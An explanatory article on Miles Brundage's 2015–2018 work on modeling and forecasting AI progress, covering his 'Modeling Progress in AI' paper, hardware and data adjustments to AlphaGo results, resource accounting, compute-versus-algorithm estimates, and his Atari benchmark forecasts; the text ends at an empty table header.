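# Miles Brundage's early work on modeling and forecasting AI progress

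## The 2016 paper "Modeling Progress in AI"

Miles Brundage is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy researcher. Between 2015 and 2018, first as a doctoral student at Arizona State University and later at the University of Oxford and the AI company OpenAI, he wrote about how fast AI improves, what causes the improvement and how predictable it is. The conceptual paper "Modeling Progress in AI" came first, followed by several analyses of headline results and by forecasts with dates and probabilities that readers could later check.

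Brundage came to the subject from energy policy. ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence* (2017) traces the change to about 2012, when Brundage was working in Washington and a friend suggested Arizona State's program on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. Brundage studied solar power and biofuels there for a while and took a few AI classes on the side. Brundage's website lists two years at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, before graduate school, then the Oxford fellowship from 2016 to 2018, OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, and a doctorate in 2019. The paper reflects the energy background by treating AI as one more technology whose progress people might measure and project.

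In 2015, people disagreed about whether and how soon AI would reach human level, matching people across most intellectual tasks, and whether it might then improve itself in a rapid "intelligence explosion". They also disagreed about how many jobs machines would take over. Brundage posted "Modeling Progress in AI" as a preprint in December 2015. The *AAAI Workshop* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it among the papers of a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. The workshop's topics included "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity", according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016).

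A few terms recur in these debates. A benchmark is a fixed test whose scores let people compare AI systems with one another and over time. The state of the art is the best result so far on a task. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Much of Brundage's later evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values) learns by trial and error to earn reward, such as points in a video game. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of experience changes those values. Readers can rarely tell from the final score how many hours people spent tuning hyperparameters.

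### The complaint

Brundage's starting point was that people on both sides of both disputes held firm views about the pace of AI but rarely explained their assumptions in enough detail for others to check them or make numerical projections of progress. Analysts of other technologies often made such projections, with some success.

Existing tests of AI were of limited help because they measure what a system can do at one time and don't show why this year's system beats last year's. Some of the best-known tests don't even record how close a system came to passing. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, gives only a pass or a fail. Forecasters had concentrated on the date of "human-level AI". If that date is decades away, nobody can check the forecast in the meantime, and the date alone doesn't show which abilities will come early or what would speed them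 up.

The literature on automation had a similar gap. Murnane and Levy (2004) thought routine tasks were easier to automate than non-routine ones. Frey and Osborne (2013) named social intelligence, creative intelligence, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks for the following two decades. Rus disagreed about perception and manipulation, arguing that machines are suited to some of those tasks and people to others. Autor thought long-established tasks were easier to automate than new ones, while Deming found that jobs drawing on social intelligence had been safer in recent decades. These theories differ on which workers are vulnerable. Brundage objected that they all assume a fixed state of the art, though the question is about decades in which it will change. This is a little hard on Frey and Osborne, who at least specified a period, but Brundage's account of their theory includes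 no way for the bottlenecks to ease as AI improves.

### What other technologies suggested

The paper relies on three findings from research on technology forecasting. Short-term forecasts do better than long-term ones, quantitative methods better than qualitative ones, and explicit models better than intuition.

One of Brundage's sources was a 2012 study of whether past technology forecasts had come true, which Carie Mullins prepared for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2026), a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more to its accuracy than most other attributes, and methods that extend quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did. Mullins also warned against forecasts that lack dates, metrics and testable events.

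The evidence for preferring models to intuition is weaker. It comes from *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which examines five cases, including the original Dartmouth conference on AI, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field and Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When Armstrong announced the paper online, he listed the superiority of models over expert judgement and the general overconfidence of experts among the principles that the cases illustrate. Five famous predictions are too few to show how often models outperform expert judgement.

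The rule about quantitative methods also needs a qualification, because Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests that a benchmark trend line is most useful for predicting when something experts already expect will happen, and less useful for predicting whether a new kind of ability will appear at all. Fye also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, which is encouraging for Brundage's project, although nothing in the data explained the difference. Research on long-range forecasting continued after the paper. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts and test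 which methods and time frames had done better.

### The parts of a model

A modeler first has to choose a level and a unit of analysis. The level might be AI as a whole, a sub-field such as speech recognition, or a single ability. The unit might be an algorithm, a trained system, or a complete agent that perceives and acts. Brundage does not prescribe one choice. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion needs a different model from someone worried about truck drivers' jobs, and a measure that is useful to one may be useless to the other.

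Brundage prefers to speak of "states of the art", in the plural. A record score means little unless one knows how much hardware, data and human effort went into it. The best result from a laboratory with thousands of processors is one state of the art, and the best result on a single machine is another. The two can change independently. If the record rises only because somebody spent more, the state of the art at a fixed budget has not changed. Brundage and several co-authors returned to the idea in a 2018 paper, "Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress". Its summary, reproduced by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research center, lists data, expert knowledge, human oversight and computing cycles among the resources that the usual performance figures leave out.

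Hardware and software are hard to separate in practice, because they are connected in at least four ways:

- An unchanged algorithm often scores better on a faster machine.
- Faster machines make methods practical that researchers already knew but could not afford to run.
- New hardware changes which algorithms are worth inventing, since a method that splits its work across many processors pays off only for people who have many processors.
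- Faster machines shorten experiments, so researchers find better algorithms sooner.

The last connection makes it hard to divide credit between hardware and software. If a team discovers an algorithm by running ten thousand trials, the published result looks like pure software progress, even though the discovery depended on hardware. An analyst who only holds the final training run's compute constant will miss this. In 2015, Brundage called for researchers to start measuring how much hardware and algorithms each contribute, and later researchers estimated those shares.

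A model of AI progress has to account for human input in two places. Researchers cause progress in the field, so the model needs some measure of research effort. Brundage cites an attempt by Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) to estimate the field's size. People also put effort into each system by tuning hyperparameters, preparing data and adapting the system to new tasks, which affects how its results should be interpreted. Two systems may reach the same score, one after months of expert adjustment to that test and the other with settings its makers had fixed in advance for dozens of tests. The second system's score is much stronger evidence of general ability, and that system takes much less work to apply to the next problem.

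Brundage also considered how progress in separate sub-fields adds up. One option was to draw on psychology, as Hernández-Orallo had done in suggesting a correspondence between AI's sub-fields and the abilities in a standard hierarchical model of human intelligence. Brundage thought the fit imperfect, partly because human and machine intelligence have different profiles of ability and partly because the division of AI into sub-fields reflects decades of idiosyncratic human decisions. The sub-fields also affect one another, since advances in machine learning improve language processing and much else.

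Even with a good map, combining systems would remain a problem, which the paper illustrates with customer service. Suppose one system handles language about as well as a human agent, another matches a person at perception, and no single system has both skills. Someone following the two sub-fields separately would record human-level performance in both and might wrongly conclude that machines can now do the job. But a customer who holds up a broken part and asks whether the warranty covers it needs an agent with both skills. Joining the systems also compounds their errors. As a hypothetical example, if each component is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and a request succeeds only when both are right, the pair succeeds 81% of the time, before any loss from the joining itself.

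To represent this, Brundage turned to research on human intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) had proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because abilities help each other grow. A model of AI could include similar interactions, positive where combining abilities improves performance and negative where integration reduces it. Brundage gave no formula, but the simplest would put the combined system's performance at L + P + cLP, where L is skill at language, P is skill at perception, and c is the sign and size of their interaction. Estimating c is hard because ten abilities make 45 pairs, each with its own unknown interaction, and in 2015 there were few integrated systems from which to estimate any of them.

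### Models for economic questions

A model meant for studying jobs has further requirements. Brundage contrasts such a model with the universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter (2007), which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The measure defines generality elegantly, but employers have no use for most of those environments, and a machine can be profitable while working in only a small fraction of them.

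Economic models therefore have to include demand for machine intelligence as well as its supply. Customers decide whether to accept service from a machine, and at what price and reliability. Researchers would have to learn these preferences from surveys or experiments, because benchmarks do not measure them. Brundage also wanted graded measures, such as the Turing Ratio of Masum and colleagues (2003), which tracks performance toward and beyond the human level, and Riedl's Lovelace Test 2.0, which tests creativity. With a graded measure, an analyst can estimate when a machine will reach the level that customers will tolerate, which may be well below or well above that of an average worker.

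Robustness matters more in a workplace than in most research. A system may beat people in nearly every case but fail so badly in the rest, and in ways a person wouldn't, that a company afraid of lawsuits will not use it. An average score does not show these failures. The human effort behind a system also matters. If experts must spend weeks adapting it to every new workplace, it may replace very few workers, even if it performs very well once adapted.

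Some of the remaining variables are mundane. Training data are plentiful for some tasks and scarce for others, so progress will be uneven in ways that have little to do with how hard the tasks are for people. Robots need sensors and moving parts, whose prices follow their own trend, and a robot may be worth buying only where wages are high. Many jobs are also bundles of tasks. Brundage takes this point from Autor and gives the example of a worker who delivers food and also engages the customer socially. A machine that carries the food does only one of these tasks, so the employer may still want the worker.

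### A program without a model

Brundage presents the paper as the defense of a research program, with some preliminary contributions. It contains no equations, datasets or fitted models, and it closes with lists of work for others to do. This work includes gathering historical rates of progress and connecting them to research effort, hardware and data, using sources such as publication counts and funding records. It also includes asking whether society should speed up or slow down particular areas of AI.

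This makes the paper hard to refute and limits what a reader can take from it. It names many variables but does not rank them, so two people could follow its advice and still disagree about nearly everything in the disputes of 2015. The paper was valuable for the questions it raised, but researchers were slow to take them up. In the *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) still complained that most AI papers tried to improve capabilities slightly rather than separate the contributions of hardware, algorithms, data and fine-tuning.

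The paper assumed that humans would cause AI progress "for the foreseeable future", so its model could represent research effort as a number of people. That assumption holds less well now. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation of the company behind the Claude models that covers 11 weeks of work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according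 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. In another METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Still, if AI accounts for even a modest part of a modest speed-up, a count of researchers no longer measures research effort, because the model's output has become one of its inputs. Brundage had left open whether AI in the near term and AI during an intelligence explosion would need different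 models, and this kind of feedback is the main reason they might.

The debate over METR's findings uses the kind of explicit model the paper called for. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms and architectures that get more out of the same compute. If capability is to grow twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, the multipliers must make up the whole difference. They must grow three times as fast if they previously supplied half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

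Finding new multipliers takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or between four and nine times. Cotra raises this figure to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The agreement is suggestive, but Cotra's figure depends on simple assumptions and the staff's on impressions of their own work.

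However, experiment compute probably increased too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labor alone raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but this does not address Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute used for experiments.

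## Adjusting AI results for hardware, data and human effort

Brundage first applied the idea of several "states of the art" to a prominent result in "AlphaGo and AI Progress", a blog post of 27 February 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, had won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, and was about to play Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Many commentators treated the win over Fan Hui as a sudden leap. Brundage asked how much of it came from better algorithms and how much from more hardware, data and people.

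AlphaGo, the program described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), relied on two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates who is winning. A tree search uses both to explore how the game might continue. With more processors, the program can examine more positions before each move, so hardware affects its strength during a match as well as during training.

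### What the hardware contributed

Go programs and players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. In the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points gives about a 76% chance, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%.

DeepMind had rated AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, allowing two seconds per move. The smallest version ran on one machine with 48 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and one GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once), and was rated about 2200. Other single-machine versions had up to 8 GPUs. The largest version, spread over many machines, had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and was rated well over 3000. Additional hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength. By the rating formula, the largest version would beat the smallest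 in about 99 games out of 100.

Rival programs ran on far less hardware. Apart from Facebook's darkfmcts3, which used 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs, Brundage found none that ran on more than about 36 CPUs. The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than a new version of Zen that had improved in January. DeepMind's chart showed a wide gap between these rivals and AlphaGo on a single machine, but that machine had 8 GPUs.

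Brundage could not say how large the gap would be on equal hardware, because nobody had run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like DeepMind's. A comparison on small machines may also be unfair to AlphaGo, because its design may benefit from hundreds of processors when a rival's does not. That would be an advantage of the algorithm, but it would show only on a large cluster.

AlphaGo's result also needed adjusting for data and human effort. The program learned from a large set of human games from KGS, an online Go server, and nobody knew how strong it would have been without them. Its team had 15 to 20 members, including some experts in computer Go, compared with one or two people at Facebook. The team also hand-coded some knowledge of Go into the search. Brundage thought the result would have been stronger evidence of general progress if DeepMind had achieved it by applying DQN, its existing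 program for Atari video games, to Go.

Brundage concluded that these adjustments should lower people's estimate of AlphaGo's significance at least slightly. He still called the result impressive because it showed that neural networks could learn high-level strategy in a reasonable time and kept improving with more hardware. He also inferred that human players occupy a narrow band in the range of possible skill. If the project had taken place 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman strength because of better hardware.

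### Predicting the Lee Sedol match

Some experts, including Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone, had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was a decade away. Brundage replied that nobody had surveyed experts systematically and that others were more optimistic. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

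Brundage put more weight on an extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the past trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. Brundage described this as one year off, although no program had yet beaten a top player when the post appeared. Lee Sedol's defeat the next month made the description accurate. But progress had slowed after 2011, and Brundage acknowledged that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015. Picking out one successful forecast afterwards also risks the selective quotation that Brundage objected to in the case of the pessimists.

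The post ends with Brundage's own extrapolation. He plotted AlphaGo's Elo rating against its number of GPUs and extended the line to the equivalent of about five minutes of calculation per move, close to the pace of the coming match. DeepMind's tests allowed two seconds per move, so the plot treats 150 times as much thinking time as if it were extra hardware. The line reached roughly 3500, about Lee Sedol's level. This assumes that extra hardware helps as much at the top as it does lower down, which Brundage noted might be false.

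On 1 March, in a Facebook comment, Brundage gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and gave a 90% chance that the winner, whichever side it was, would win 4–1 or 5–0. The second forecast is bolder. For four or more wins in five games to be 90% likely, the stronger player must have about an 89% chance of winning each game, assuming the chance is the same every time. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points. Brundage was therefore unsure who was stronger but confident that the gap was large, as expected if human skill occupies a narrow band.

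AlphaGo won 4–1, and both forecasts came true. Brundage claimed little credit, since many people had expected AlphaGo to win, and two forecasts about one match are weak evidence of skill. The original comment was not public, though Brundage repeated the figures on Twitter during the match. The result did not test the GPU plot, because DeepMind had changed the hardware and also given the version that played Lee Sedol larger networks and more training.

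### AlphaGo Zero

Brundage had also said in advance that if a program could reach comparable strength by learning only from games against itself, people should raise their estimates of how general the methods are and how well they scale.

DeepMind reported such a program, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. It started with random moves and knew only the rules. Its single network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search guided by the network finds better moves, and training adjusts the network to predict both those moves and the result of the game. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the process repeats.

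AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had the highest rating when DeepMind compared the versions at five seconds per move:

| Version | Hardware during play | Elo rating | Learned from human games |
|---|---|---|---|
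| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60 online games against top players) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | No |

Learning from self-play removes most of the need to adjust for data. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Earlier versions had benefited from starting with human games, but the later design did not need them.

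AlphaGo Zero rated more than 1,400 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs, so the hardware used during play cannot explain the improvement. DeepMind measured part of the algorithmic contribution directly by training several network designs on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055, nearly as high as the whole AlphaGo Fan system. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the program's growing efficiency first to hardware gains and "more recently" to algorithmic advances.

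However, much of the computation had moved from the match to the training. The three-day run generated 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is roughly 390 million seconds of search, enough to occupy 1,500 machines for three days. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it had enough compute to generate millions of its own. The human effort did not shrink much either, since the paper has 17 authors. The result passes Brundage's test for the generality of the methods, but a laboratory with little compute could not have produced it.

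### Keeping account of the costs

Comparisons like these depend on good records. Brundage and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, compiled a collection of measurements of AI progress. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, merged it with several others for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They sorted the data into problems, such as image classification, and metrics for each problem. They defined a measurement as the score that a particular team or program achieved at a particular time. This is enough to draw a trend line, but the definition does not include the hardware, data or human effort used to achieve the score. The project was active only during 2017, and the foundation now keeps it as an archive.

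The next year, Brundage and five co-authors proposed a fuller account in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin et al., 2018). The paper lists eight resources that an AI system may need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. Human manipulation covers work such as teaching a robot, but labeled data can count as data even though people did the labeling.

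"Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress" represents a system's value to a particular user as a function of its performance and its use of the eight resources. In the simplest case, this value is the benefit of the performance minus the total cost of the resources. Users can rank the same systems differently. A large company may welcome a small improvement that needs much more compute, while a researcher with one computer gains nothing from it.

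Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count costs over a system's whole life, adding the cost of creating it to the cost of adapting it to each application. Suppose one speech recognizer costs $1 million to build and $10,000 to adapt for each customer, while a more general one costs $2 million to build and $1,000 to adapt. The general system is cheaper in total once there are at least 112 customers, though the two might score the same on a benchmark. They also count costs that fall on outsiders. For example, an automated telephone service may save a company money but waste its customers' time.

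Even when nobody knows how much each resource is worth, researchers can look for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on every dimension. A new system counts as progress if it extends the front in a region that somebody values. The paper also credits systems slightly behind the front if they make trade-offs easier or take a very different approach, because the leading approach may stall.

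The researchers used the AlphaGo family as their worked example, comparing the systems on performance, computation and human manipulation. They measured human manipulation by the Elo rating of the players a system had learned from. To compare computation across chips, they treated one second-generation TPU as equal to 3 first-generation TPUs, 36 GPUs or 180 CPUs. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the Pareto front. AlphaGo Fan was not on it because AlphaGo Zero played better, needed less computation and used no human games.

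AlphaGo Lee must have used less computation than AlphaGo Zero to stay on the front, since it was worse on the other two dimensions. This seems odd because AlphaGo Lee played on 48 TPUs and AlphaGo Zero on 4, but the estimates include training as well as play. They are also rough, because the published papers gave only partial computation figures for three of the five systems. Counting all the machines that generated AlphaGo Zero's games might even put AlphaGo Fan back on the front.

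The fifth system, AlphaZero, was not on the front, although it had mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. The researchers still call it a breakthrough because of its generality, which was not one of the three dimensions. The results therefore depend heavily on which dimensions are chosen. But if more are added, so that there are eight resources to compare, nearly every system will be best on at least one and few will be excluded from the front. Users would then need to decide for themselves how much they value each resource.

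### Compute and algorithms since then

In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Brundage cited a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who found that algorithmic progress in several areas of computing contributed 50–100% as much to performance as hardware progress did. Algorithms therefore supplied between a third and a half of the two combined. Some recent estimates for large AI models are above that range, and others are below it.

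*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly growth rates: 1.5 times from better hardware for the money, 2.5 times from higher spending on hardware, and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Because the factors multiply, their contributions should be compared by their logarithms. Better hardware and higher spending together give 3.75 times as much compute a year. The logarithm of 3 is 83% of the logarithm of 3.75, so algorithms contributed 83% as much as compute, which is within Grace's range. But most of the growth in compute came from spending, and algorithms contributed about 2.7 times as much as better hardware alone.

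Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that algorithms played a much smaller role in the best models. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 24% as much as compute, or about half the low end of Grace's range. The 7.5-fold figure somewhat understates the contribution of algorithms because it excludes techniques that only one developer had. Even after allowing for those techniques, the researchers attribute 80–90% of frontier performance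 to compute.

Algorithms matter more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold, which Mertens and colleagues attribute about equally to shared algorithmic progress and developers' private techniques. Tracking the best score would therefore suggest that compute drives progress, even though algorithms get much more of the credit when the measure is the least compute needed for an adequate score. Brundage wanted to capture this distinction by using "states of the art" in the plural.

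Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 9-fold a year for the models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, algorithms contribute 83% as much as compute at the 3-fold rate and about 310% as much at the 60-fold rate.

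The disagreement affects forecasts of how AI might speed up its own development. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without additional computer hardware or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, ranging from 0% of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the results more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

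More data may not produce a single estimate of algorithmic progress, because an algorithm's value can depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they changed the balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so developers would have gained much less from them if they had not kept buying more compute. The evidence involves extrapolation, and the exact figures depend on how quickly LSTMs would have improved with scale.

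Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. This works if, as in Cotra's model, capability equals the quality of the algorithms (A) times training compute (T). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability equals T times the smaller of A and T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. Under this model, it makes little sense to assign fixed percentages of progress to compute and algorithms. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up and looked for them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

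## Forecasting Atari scores by extending trend lines

Brundage's most quantitative forecasts were about Atari video games. Researchers had been testing deep reinforcement learning on these games since 2013 and scoring it in much the same way each time, so he could extend the trend in their results.

### How the Atari test works

The benchmark consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An algorithm receives the screen image and the points it earns, and has to learn which buttons to press. According to *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), researchers picked most of the games by starting from Wikipedia's list of 381, keeping the 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode, and drawing 50 at random. Drawing at random makes the games less likely to favor one method.

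Researchers normally use the same algorithm and hyperparameters for every game but train a separate copy on each. A high score shows that the method can learn many games, although no single trained copy plays them all.

Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

normalized score = 100% × (agent's points − random points) / (human points − random points)

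Random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%. The human was a professional game tester who practiced each game for about two hours and then played without sound, pauses or saved games. Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *The Reactor*, list the points for every game. Three games show how the formula works for DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program:

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | DQN's normalized score |
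|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,620.0 | 20% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 114% |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,667.9 | 196,760.4 | 12,793% |

The median of these scores is 114%, and the mean is about 4,300%. Video Pinball accounts for nearly all of the mean, because the tester beat random play by only 1,411 points and the formula divides by that gap. If DQN doubled its points in Video Pinball, the mean would roughly double and the median would stay at 114%. The same problem arises with the full set of games. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced an improvement to DQN, calls the mean unreliable because Video Pinball contributes so much to it.

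Scores also depend on how each test game begins. With "no-op starts", the agent does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, before it starts playing. With "human starts", it takes over from a position a human player reached. Scores are usually lower with human starts, partly because an agent may have learned openings that work only from its usual starting point.

### The forecast for 2016

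In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores that any single algorithm had achieved so far, and fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to each series. If a score rose from 50% to 100% in one year, the line would add 50 percentage points a year and reach 200% two years later, while the curve would double the score each year and reach 400%. Brundage assumed that the next scores would fall between the two and estimated a range from the graph by eye. In May, Brundage predicted that if progress was fairly predictable, the median with no-op starts would be "in the vicinity of" 190–250% by the end of the year.

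The graph had no error bars, and Brundage noted that a serious attempt would include them. The gap between the line and the curve shows how much two guesses about the trend differ, not how widely results scatter around a trend, so it can't tell us how likely the range is to be right. Brundage later suggested a method by Farmer and Lafond, which bases error bars on how much past rates of progress varied and how many data points there are.

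In January 2017, Brundage added two results to the graph, one near the bottom of the range and one near the top, and concluded that the forecast "seems to have been about right". He said only that they came from papers DeepMind had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The higher result was almost certainly from an agent called UNREAL, and the lower one was probably from another called ACER.

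Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, reported a median of 250% for UNREAL. UNREAL builds on A3C, a DeepMind algorithm in which many copies of an agent play at once and update a shared network. It adds practice tasks, such as making parts of the picture change and predicting the next reward, so that the network can learn even when points are rare. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, created ACER by giving A3C a memory of past play to learn from. They plotted its median as a curve, and Gruslys and colleagues took a best score of about 190% from that curve.

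ACER used the same settings for every game and ran on one machine without a GPU. Jaderberg and colleagues tuned UNREAL separately for each game by trying 50 random combinations of settings, or 2,850 training runs in all. Picking the best runs after seeing their scores raises the result partly through luck, and anyone with a new game would have to repeat the search.

In his January 2018 review, Brundage put the best median score of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% with settings tuned for each game. The forecast therefore succeeds if tuned agents count, but misses by about 40 points if every game must use the same settings, the rule Brundage applied to the 2017 forecasts.

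Even the success with tuned agents is doubtful. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists UNREAL's median as 250% with human starts and 331% with no-op starts, the condition Brundage had named. By that measure, UNREAL was far above the range. Among agents with fixed settings, the paper lists 172% for Prioritized Dueling, an improved version of DQN. ACER's 190% just reaches the range, but the curve records the highest score so far and ignores any later decline. The 2016 results fell on both sides of the forecast, so calling it "about right" is fair only because its wording, "in the vicinity of", was so loose.

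### The forecasts for 2017

UNREAL's score also influenced the next forecasts. Brundage thought that only the higher of the two new points counted, because he was trying to predict the best score. He also thought the median might be growing exponentially. Under the rule in the 2018 review, UNREAL's score would not have been on the graph.

Brundage made six forecasts about game benchmarks for the end of 2017. They included Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game at which most algorithms scored nothing, and Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of three-dimensional mazes and laser-tag arenas. Marc Bellemare, the lead author of the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, helped Brundage rule on the Atari forecasts a year later:

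| Forecast | Confidence | Result | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | 434% | True |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | 434% | True |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Above 1,500% | True |
| A3C's Atari score from 5% of the data | 70% | Probably achieved | True |
| Montezuma's Revenge above 120% | 70% | No reliable score above 120% | False |
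| Labyrinth mean and median above 120% | 60% | 165% and 133.5% | True |

Together, the two median forecasts gave a 60% chance to 400–500%, a 20% chance to 300–400% and a 20% chance to everything else. The result fell between 400% and 500%, the range Brundage thought most likely. But both forecasts came true because of a single agent, Ape-X, so they are closer to one success than to two.

### Ape-X and the compute objection

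*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six earlier improvements to DQN in one agent, which reached a median of 223%. Horgan and colleagues nearly doubled that with Ape-X, mainly by changing how the agent collects experience. Hundreds of copies of the agent play the game at the same time, each with a different tendency to try random moves. They send their experiences to a shared memory, along with a measure of how surprising each one was. A single learner trains the network mostly on the surprising experiences and regularly sends the updated network back to the copies.

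| | Rainbow | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|
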